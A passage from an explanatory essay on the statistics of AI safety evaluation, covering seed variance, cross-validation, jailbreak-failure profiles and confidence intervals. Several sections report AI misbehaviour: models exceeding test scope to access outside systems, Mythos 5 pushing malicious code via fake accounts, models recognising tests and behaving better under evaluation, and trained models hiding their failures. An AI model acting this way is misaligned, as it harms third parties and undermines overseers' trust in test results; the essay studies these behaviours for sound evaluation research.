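Luo and Barber's theorem limits what a tester can learn from a given amount of data, however much computing power the tester has. The theorem treats the dataset as random. A developer who instead treats it as fixed, and asks only how results vary with the seed, can draw as many seeds as it has the computing power to train with. For a method as simple as nearest neighbours, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, a statistician who knows the data distribution can also calculate R(A) directly. But the same limits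 apply to showing that a new training procedure is better than an old one. Luo and Barber treat the pair as a single procedure that produces two models, which makes the comparison another case of EvaluateAlg.

### Why stability rarely helps

One might reply that sensible training procedures don't collapse because of a single example. Luo and Barber measure this kind of stability by β, the average change in the loss on a new input when someone deletes one training example. For a procedure without internal randomness, they show that

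E|R(f) − R(A)| ≤ 2nβ

If β is much smaller than 1/n, nearly all training runs produce models with about the same risk, so a held-out test of one model evaluates both that model and the training procedure. But if the tester can assume only that β ≤ 2/n, the limit on the test's power is the same as with no assumption about β.

This is because the sabotaged procedure is very stable. With a million training examples, the bad example will appear in one training set in 100 if its frequency is only about 1 in 100 million. Deleting a given example makes a difference only if it is the bad one, so β is about 0.00000001, or 200 times smaller than 2/n. Yet one run in 100 ends in disaster, because each of the million examples has a small chance of being the bad one. The inequality is almost exact here, since 2nβ is 0.02 and the average distance between R(f) and R(A) is 0.0198.

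A tester who wanted to rely on stability would also have to justify assuming it. Luo and Barber cite an earlier theorem by Kim and Barber showing that black-box experiments face similar limits when used to establish stability itself. They add that even fairly simple algorithms often vary too much between datasets for one model's risk to approximate the average risk.

### What cross-validation estimates

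When data are scarce, people often prefer cross-validation to setting examples aside. They usually divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They average the ten error rates to get the estimate, then train a final model on all the data, which leaves nothing to test it on. Dietterich described this as replacing one question with another, because researchers estimate how accurate the algorithm is on training sets of about this size and use the answer to predict the final model's accuracy.

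*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) examines this substitution for linear regression by ordinary least squares, the method in the earlier learning-curve example, with Gaussian noise in the answers. In this setting, the estimated weights are statistically independent of the residuals, the errors left over after fitting. For given inputs, the final model's true error depends only on the estimated weights, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the two are independent. Cross-validation therefore can't detect whether unlucky noise made this model worse than average. Two researchers with the same inputs but different noise could swap their cross-validation results, and each would judge their own model just as accurately.

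Bates and colleagues conclude that in this setting cross-validation and other common methods, such as the bootstrap, estimate R(A) better than R(f). With few weights and many examples, R(f) and R(A) are nearly equal, so the distinction matters little in practice. When the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, the gap shrinks no faster than the random error in the estimate, so it never becomes negligible by comparison.

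The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no prediction problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, in which intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The standard formula assumes that the measured errors are independent, but, as with the jackknife+, they are not. In many of their experiments, a modified method called nested cross-validation gave wider intervals that covered the final model's own error at close to the intended rate. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) instead constructs intervals for average performance over training sets. It does so even for rules that recommend medical treatments, although a patient receives the recommendation of one particular fitted rule.

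Cross-validation estimates R(A) in linear regression with Gaussian noise, even though Luo and Barber proved that black-box tests can reveal very little about R(A). It can do so because the assumptions of that setting rule out a single training example that ruins the model. Without such an assumption, cross-validation is subject to the same limit as any other black-box test.

A similar substitution occurs when a developer tests a model on held-out data and then retrains on all the data, including the test examples. The test result applies to the model that the developer has discarded. Bates and colleagues find that this makes little practical difference to average error in linear regression. There is less reason to rely on this finding in a safety case for a large network. The developer can avoid the problem by testing the weights it will deploy.

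### Test conditions that differ from use

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests. There must be enough tests, the test inputs must represent the inputs the model gets in use, and good results must reflect a real safety property rather than a learned ability to pass the tests. These conditions must hold for held-out testing of one model to have a clear advantage over testing the training procedure.

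Testers can be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, so the tests sampled a combination of conditions that nobody had intended. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that accompany released models. This is standard in such tests, but it is another difference from ordinary use.

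In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the exact binomial formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36% for the rate in that exercise. It does not apply to the same model doing office work with its safeguards on.

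### Failures too rare to sample

Rarer failures take more failure-free tests to rule out. Kaur calculates how much a test result should shift someone's belief about whether a model gives harmful answers at a given rate or at half that rate. The following figures are for 520 independent prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and for someone who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely.

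| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is strong evidence in the first row but very weak evidence in the third. Even one harmful answer in the first row would still support the lower rate, because we would expect about five at a rate of 1%. Kaur also shows that if a tester can run at most 100,000 independent tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

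Testers can learn more from each attempt by trying to provoke failures. Kaur considers a hypothetical campaign that would draw harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign draws out no harmful behaviour, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. For the rates in the second row, the same shift would take about 4,400 clean prompts. But the tester has to know the two percentages, and the natural way to learn them is to try the campaign on other models already known to be safe or unsafe, so the claim about one model then depends partly on evidence from a population of models.

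### Models that recognise tests

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that two Claude models could distinguish evaluation from deployment when prompted to do so. If a model can do this, its test results may not be independent. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, the results together can carry no more information than that policy does. Further clean answers might then add little evidence beyond the first, even if there are a thousand of them.

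The July exercise shows how hard it can be to tell what part recognising a test plays in a model's behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran simulated versions of the exercise, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that nobody was real therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend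 that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but also said more often that they were being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the tests explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The attack rate alone cannot show which explanation is right, because either could produce the same fall. Suppose an old model attacks in 20% of runs, both in tests and in real use. If a new model acts the same way, except that it recognises three-quarters of tests and behaves well in those, it would attack in only 5% of tests but still in 20% of real cases.

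Training more models by the same procedure and giving them the same tests would not help either, because those models might also recognise the tests. To tell the two explanations apart, testers need situations that the models cannot distinguish from real use, or records of real use.

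## How much identically trained networks differ

The more a quantity varies between runs of the same training procedure, the less we can infer about other networks from measuring one. Researchers measure this between-run variance by repeating the training and changing only the seed. It is much larger for some quantities than for others. Two networks trained this way can solve a similar share of problems while one reports its failures three times as often as the other.

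### Different answers from the same network

A language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities that its weights determine. A sampling seed, which is separate from the training seed, fixes these choices, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. The same network can therefore refuse a harmful request once and comply when the request is repeated.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four models 20 times, using four temperatures and five sampling seeds. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the answers did not all fall into the same category (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely word, the category changed for 5–12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to mistakes by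 the AI judge that sorted the answers.

Variation among one model's answers is not between-run variance, because the weights do not change. Model risk, R(f), already averages over this randomness, so sampling more answers only improves the estimate of R(f). But sampling noise can look like a difference between runs. If a model refuses a request half the time, its measured refusal rate over 20 answers has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so two identical models sampled this way will often seem to differ by 10 points or more on that request.

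Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined randomness in both training and testing. They fine-tuned two small language models on two sets of harmless instructions, with five training seeds for each combination, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. Repeating the test on a single fine-tuned model gave noticeably different scores. When the training seed also varied, the widest gap among many comparisons was between one model that fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another that fulfilled 82%. The typical spread was smaller. The direction of the effect was much more stable than its size, since fine-tuning made the model fulfil more unsafe requests for every combination of model and data.

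### Why overall accuracy varies so little

Limited test sets add another kind of noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of photographs in ten categories. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst networks were 1.4 points apart. Gaps this large had worried researchers because the leading methods on this benchmark often differed by less than 1 point.

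Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other, so a seed's advantage was mostly limited to particular images. Errors on different images were also nearly independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% did so for another. If the two were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

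Independence makes it possible to calculate how much test scores should vary even if all the networks are equally good. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong and n the number of images. Any variance beyond the calculated amount is an estimate of real differences in model risk:

Var(R(f)) ≈ Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of R(f) itself was only 0.033 points. For this procedure and dataset, an accurate estimate of the average error would therefore also have been accurate for almost any single network.

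Repeated training of language models has partly confirmed this. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, changing only the initial weights. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions on how a passage continues, the final scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, it was 1.75 points. Both are well below the 95% margin of error from the limited number of questions, which was 0.9 points for HellaSwag and 4 points for HumanEval. The comparison makes the training procedure look slightly more consistent than it is, because all ten models answered the same questions and so shared any luck in the choice of questions.

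Results for smaller models have been less reassuring. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights using eight seeds and found that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the order of the data was fixed, though HellaSwag scores were again fairly stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning procedure with different seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice what one would expect from the usual error bar for a limited test set.

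Jordan had already found two exceptions. The first was an unstable training procedure. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-Large, an older language model, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-Base. The second was a change in the inputs. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. Safety cases often depend on how a model handles unusual inputs, and the runs in this experiment differed most on those inputs.

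### Equal scores from different mistakes

Jordan's networks were almost equally accurate but misclassified different images. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means identical answers.

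Two of the 50 models, both of the largest size, were outliers in accuracy. Both had also shown sudden spikes in training loss, which a developer can see during training. Bad runs of this kind resemble those of procedure B in the earlier example, because a simple check on the particular run reveals them.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of some of the same models. For part of training, models with different seeds became less alike even as each got better at predicting text. The larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Predictions of common words were fairly consistent across seeds, but predictions of rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start. Rare words contribute little to average loss, so a stable average can hide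 these differences.

Sometimes the runs split into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, one group of networks could do the longer sums and another could not, with few in between. They also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last layers with random values 80 times, each time retraining it on text that included some multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, some of the resulting models scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while the others scored 25% or more, so the average score was not typical of either group.

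### Refusals after identical safety training

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether safety training fails in the same places when someone repeats the whole training process. They started with 75 base models, with a billion weights each, from *DataDecide* (2025), a public collection that includes models trained on 25 text datasets, or "data recipes", with three pretraining seeds per dataset. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same post-training but a different order of examples, which gave 150 models.

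Every model then gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get past its refusals, and an automated judge marked which answers were refusals. The result for each model is a profile of 3,212 failure rates. Chang and colleagues correlated the profiles of every pair of models and removed the effect of sampling noise with a standard correction:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability comes from comparing the model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. The correction separates differences between models from variation among a single model's own answers.

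| What the two models share | Correlation of refusal failures |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Measured by squared correlation, one model's profile accounts for 97% of the variance in another's when both are built on the same pretraining run, and 66% when they come from separate runs on the same data. Changing the data as well reduces the share only to 61%. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 data recipes. Much of the remaining agreement arises because some prompts are easy or hard for all the models. Chang and colleagues could still use the profiles to match a model to its own pretraining run, out of 75, every time.

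Two checks support the result. With different safety data, the gap between sharing a run and sharing only a data recipe was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 answers from four of the models by hand. The judge had missed many refusals, so its average failure rate was 53%, compared with a corrected estimate of 28%. The gap remained with human labels, at 0.156 without the noise correction, but the 95% interval was wide (0.036 to 0.294).

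How often a model fails depends more on the data than where it fails does. Chang and colleagues split the variance in overall failure rate into three parts:

- 49% came from the data recipe (95% interval 12–70%).
- 32% came from the base model, meaning differences between pretraining runs on the same data (16–59%).
- 19% came from the post-training seed (11–37%).

A developer with a fixed training procedure has only one data recipe, so the only remaining sources of variance are pretraining and post-training. By these estimates, pretraining would account for about 63% of the between-run variance in failure rate and post-training for 37%. Based on the judge's labels, a single model's failure rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points. Even a developer who knew that average exactly would typically be off by about that much when predicting one model's rate.

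Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, also traced behaviour to pretraining. They fine-tuned two language models on each other's instruction data, with three seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when someone rewords the question. Models with the same pretrained base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did, and the fine-tuning seed made only a small difference. However, the two base models differed in design, data and training run, so this experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

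### Repeating a run with the same seed

The seed explains little of what models from one pretraining run have in common. Chang and colleagues trained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, using the same initial weights and data order, but on their own hardware. After safety training, models from different runs with this seed had a correlation of 0.844. That is much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data than to the 0.985 for models that share a run. Even models from the two reruns, which shared hardware as well as the seed, had a correlation of only 0.851.

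They also trained versions that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with the original. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for runs that shared neither. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of their loss was about 0.008 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, and almost as large when only one did.

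The likely reason is that rounding differences grow during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. A safety case therefore cannot identify a model by its training procedure and seed unless the developer has fixed the order of every operation, as Donaghy and colleagues did. Otherwise, an auditor who repeats the run will get a different network, whose refusals may fail on different prompts.

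### Behaviour that training leaves open

Reinforcement learning can make some behaviours far less predictable than the skill it rewards. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. They then measured how often models that failed admitted it, rather than saying nothing or presenting the wrong answer as correct.

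| Model | Training runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

For the first model, the standard deviation between runs was 3.9 times as large for admitting failure as for solving puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, the model admitted 68% of its failures. Afterwards, the average over the 20 runs was 63%, with ten runs above the starting level and ten below. One run reduced the rate to 26%, so the small change in the average does not show how much training can change this behaviour in a single run.

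Rounding was again enough to change the outcome. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such settings, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with identical settings gave exactly the same result all five times. Runs could also diverge after the halfway point. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten continuations from the same saved halfway point ended between 11% and 88%. The typical spread was smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

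Identically trained networks may differ in a behaviour because training doesn't specify when it should occur. Feng and colleagues included the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question" in training examples without any rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When they added a marker to each prompt that determined whether the phrase should appear, all 20 runs followed the rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end.

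This may also explain why the post-training seed had so little effect on the pattern of refusals in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. Their safety training included explicit examples of refusals, and they stopped before reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so a small early difference in those answers can change what it learns next.

Developers can reduce this variance. When Feng and colleagues penalised models for drifting from their starting behaviour on failed attempts, how often the models admitted failure varied much less between runs. With the penalty, the smaller models solved fewer puzzles, while a model with 7 billion weights solved slightly more.

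### Certified robustness

Researchers can mathematically prove a safety property for some networks, but the results can vary even more between identically trained networks than tested behaviour does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks with different seeds to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, they used a program to try to prove that no change to the pixels within a set limit could alter the network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the percentage of images for which the proof succeeded.

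Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points across the ten networks, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%. Certified robustness averaged 54.3% at one limit, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Having only 100 images could account for at most 5 points of that deviation. The choice of limit matters more, because average certified robustness drops steeply near it, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. A difference of only about 0.001 in how much change each network could withstand would therefore be enough to produce the observed spread.

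Le and Cao also compared each network's results on two sets of 50 images to check whether seeds that did well on one set also did well on the other. For the digits, the correlation between the two sets was at least 0.966, so the networks did differ. For photographs of Mars that might show frost, the correlation was as low as 0.311. The standard deviation for these photographs was between 5 and 12 points, depending on the limit. Noise from the small number of images could explain nearly all of a standard deviation near 5 points, and would also weaken the correlation.

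Le and Cao conclude that picking the most robust seed is unreliable. The proofs still hold, because each one concerns a fixed set of weights and doesn't depend on other training runs. But a developer can infer little from one network's robustness figure about the next network trained with the same procedure.

### The cost of repeating runs

Most of these experiments used small models because training a large model repeatedly takes a lot of computing time. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights each. According to Chang and colleagues, each model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a specialised AI chip, so one chip would need about 17 years to train all ten.

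Ten runs are enough to estimate a standard deviation roughly, but they provide little information about rare bad runs. Even if a developer could check every run perfectly and found no fault in ten, up to 26% of runs could still be faulty at 95% confidence, by the formula for clean tests, (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. Finding a fault that affects one run in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs, or 45 million chip-hours, even at this modest size.

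Detecting a small change in a procedure's average also takes many runs. If the standard deviation between runs is σ, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16σ²/Δ² runs of each version of the procedure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points for reinforcement learning. Detecting a 5-point improvement would then take about 16 runs of each version, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 100.

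Fluctuations within one training run give some indication of how much runs differ. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained models with a billion weights using ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also tended to have scores that fluctuated more near the end of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). This helps a developer identify noisy benchmarks without training many models. However, *What Broke & Why* warns against using such fluctuations to calculate how many seeds a comparison needs. The two positions are compatible because the two kinds of variation can be strongly correlated without being equal in size.

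To use less compute, a developer could repeat only the post-training, starting from the base model it means to deploy. Going by the figures from Chang and colleagues, this would reveal about a third of the between-run variance in overall failure rate, but very little of the variation in which prompts cause failures. It could reveal much more for behaviours like admitting failure, where reinforcement learning itself makes the runs differ.

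### From small models to large ones

Larger models are often more consistent across training runs in what they can do. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the PolyPythias models on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all ten models at both 160 million and 410 million weights did, although at different points in training. Similarly, in the Qwen experiment by Zhao and colleagues, all 80 versions of a model three times the size learned to give valid answers on the mix of data that had split the smaller model's runs into two groups.

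Even the largest systems may still vary from run to run. Zhao and colleagues found that runs split into groups around the size at which a capability first becomes learnable. A larger model may therefore be reliable at tasks where small models vary, but still vary on tasks at the edge of its own abilities. If a dangerous capability lies at that edge, a small model may show no sign of it, and testing one large model may not show whether the next run will have it.

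The evidence on safety behaviour is weaker. Chang and colleagues compared models from one pretraining run with models from separate runs on the same data at three sizes. The gap in correlation was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. That range of sizes is too narrow to predict the gap in a model hundreds of times larger. Training runs of Feng and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model still varied widely in admitting failure. But the runs also differed more in how many puzzles they solved, and the model learned to report failures from instructions in the prompt, so this is not a clean test of the effect of size.

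Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two seeds each. Only two showed the effect with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others, including one with 671 billion, showed it with only one seed. This difference between seeds partly reflects the cut-off for statistical significance. In one of the three, a model with 70 billion weights, the fine-tuning lowered alignment scores by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other, and only the larger drop was significant. None of the models with fewer than 20 billion weights showed the effect with either seed, so testing only those models would have missed it.

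## What a guarantee given in advance means after training

A developer who knows that 95% of training runs succeed still deploys the model from only one run. The 95% is the expected success rate before anyone draws the data. Afterwards, the data may show that this run is one of the easy cases or one of the hard ones, and 95% is then too low for an easy case or too high for a hard one. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1930s, often using two small examples.

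### Two instruments and a coin

*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a coin toss decides whether a scientist uses a precise instrument or a crude one. The scientist knows which instrument is in use, takes one reading, and tests whether some quantity is zero or positive, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The obvious rule is to declare the quantity positive if the reading is more than 1.64 of that instrument's standard errors above zero. Each instrument then has a 5% false-alarm rate.

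Another rule detects more real effects with the same overall rate of false alarms. It sets the cut-off at 1.28 standard errors for the crude instrument and 5 for the precise one. The precise instrument can detect the effects that matter even with the stricter cut-off, and it gives almost no false alarms. The crude instrument can therefore give false alarms nearly 10% of the time without raising the average above 5%.

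But each reading comes from one instrument, not an average of the two. If the coin chose the crude one, the chance of a false alarm was 10%, even though the coin could have chosen the other. Cox accepts the more powerful rule, with some doubts, for someone who wants a good long-run record, but rejects it for someone who wants to know "what we can learn from the data that we have".

*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives a version with intervals. A physicist can get 68% coverage overall by reporting intervals that contain the true value 37% of the time with the crude instrument and almost always with the precise one. If the crude instrument is ten times less precise, these intervals are on average nearly 30% shorter than intervals with 68% coverage for each instrument. Designing a method only for average performance can therefore favour intervals that mislead the half of its users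 who have the crude instrument.

### Two bubbles from a submarine

The other example comes from Welch's *On Confidence Limits and Sufficiency, with Particular Reference to Parameters of Location* (1939). *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) retells it as the story of a lost submarine with a rescue hatch exactly halfway along it. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. If the submarine is one unit long, each bubble is within half a unit of the hatch. Each is equally likely to be on either side of the hatch, so half the time the bubbles are on opposite sides and the interval between them contains the hatch.

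Once the rescuers see that the bubbles are a distance d apart, they know the hatch is in a stretch of length 1 − d centred on the bubbles' midpoint, because it must be within half a unit of both bubbles. *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem* (Almudevar, 2026) shows that, for a known d, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length 1 − d centred on the hatch. The interval between the bubbles, which has length d, therefore contains the hatch with probability d/(1 − d) if d is less than one half, and with certainty otherwise.

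| Distance between the bubbles | How often the interval contains the hatch |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.50 or more | 100% |

The average over all distances is 50%, as guaranteed. But rescuers who report 50% confidence are badly mistaken when the bubbles are 0.05 or 0.9 apart.

### Relevant subsets and the conditionality principle

The statistician R. A. Fisher thought that a probability applies to a single case only if nobody can recognise a subset of cases, including this one, in which the frequency is different. Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, made the idea precise. In the form that Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, use, a feature of the data is relevant if there is some ε > 0 such that, among datasets with that feature, a method with overall coverage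 γ has

coverage ≤ γ − ε for every value of the unknown quantity, or coverage ≥ γ + ε for every value

The words "for every value" matter because anyone can find features of the data that change the coverage in a direction that depends on the unknown value. For example, if we condition on the complete dataset, the coverage is either 0 or 1, but we don't know which. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) distinguishes merely recognisable subsets from relevant ones, where the coverage is off in the same direction whatever the true value is.

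If there is a relevant subset, an opponent can exploit anyone who uses the overall coverage as betting odds. Suppose a rescuer offers even odds on every interval between two bubbles. An opponent who bets against the interval only when the bubbles are less than a third of a unit apart will win 80% of those bets.

Relevant subsets also occur in practice. Physicists often measure a quantity that cannot be negative, such as a mass, with an instrument whose noise can push the reading below zero. A standard 95% upper limit adds 1.64 standard errors to the reading. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (2011) calculates that when the reading is below zero, this limit is correct at most 90% of the time, whatever the true value. Buehler and Feddersen proved in 1963 that the standard intervals for an average also have relevant subsets, contrary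 to what Fisher had believed (Zabell, 1992).

The usual remedy is the conditionality principle, which requires us to calculate error rates only over datasets that share the observed value of an ancillary statistic. An ancillary statistic is a feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity, such as the result of Cox's coin toss or the distance between the bubbles. For the crude instrument, this gives the cut-off of 1.64 standard errors.

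The principle can be harder to apply when a problem has several ancillary statistics. *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence* (2022) shows that one of them can become informative when the distribution of another changes. Statisticians then need a further rule for choosing what to condition on.

### Long-run records, severe tests and probabilities

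Jerzy Neyman developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. People who use his method calculate an interval and then act as if the true value were inside it. If they always do this with 95% intervals, they will be right 95% of the time. Neyman never claimed that a particular interval had a 95% probability of containing the true value. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, Neyman (1956) objected that Fisher's rival theory was built without regard to the fact that a valid probability statement about random quantities usually stops being valid once we replace them with their observed values.

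Pawitan and colleagues point out that the same long-run frequency holds across different problems, not only across repetitions of one experiment. A regulator that requires a valid 95% limit for every system it examines can therefore expect at most about 5% of those limits to be wrong.

Almudevar defends confidence intervals by asking what the rescuers want to use them for. Suppose they want a 50% chance of success and the shortest search on average. The best policy is to search the whole possible stretch if the bubbles are more than about 0.29 apart, and otherwise not to search at all. Every search then succeeds, but half of the submarines get no search. The best interval depends on the aim. This is a good answer for someone planning many rescues with limited resources, but for a crew that knows the distance between its bubbles, the chance of rescue is either 0 or 100%.

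The philosopher Deborah Mayo also starts from error rates, but uses them to judge the evidence in one case. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test if the data fit it and would probably have fit it less well had it been false. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure. A model that fails on exactly 1 demand in 1,000 would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once, so the claim that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 has passed with a severity of 95%. The severity is only 26% for the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. It is zero for the claim that the model lacks the hidden fault of procedure C, because the tests cannot reveal that fault.

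Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. It depends on what the instrument in use could have detected, so Mayo agrees with Cox about the crude instrument.

Bayesians want the probability that the hatch is in this interval, given these two bubbles. To calculate it, they need a prior probability for every possible location. If all locations were equally likely beforehand, the hatch is now equally likely to be anywhere in the stretch of length 1 − d, so the middle half of that stretch contains it with probability 50%. This interval also has 50% coverage at every distance, so here the Bayesian answer satisfies the conditionality principle too. Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid contradictory probabilities for one interval. One is to refuse to assign any, as Neyman did, and the other is to always condition on the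 data, as Bayesians do.

Bousquet, in *Remarks on Statistical Learning Theory*, objects that Bayesian error bars are correct only if the prior is, and that a single experiment cannot test the prior. But Cox says there is general agreement on using Bayes's theorem when the case really was selected at random, with known probabilities. A good record of past training runs could provide such probabilities.

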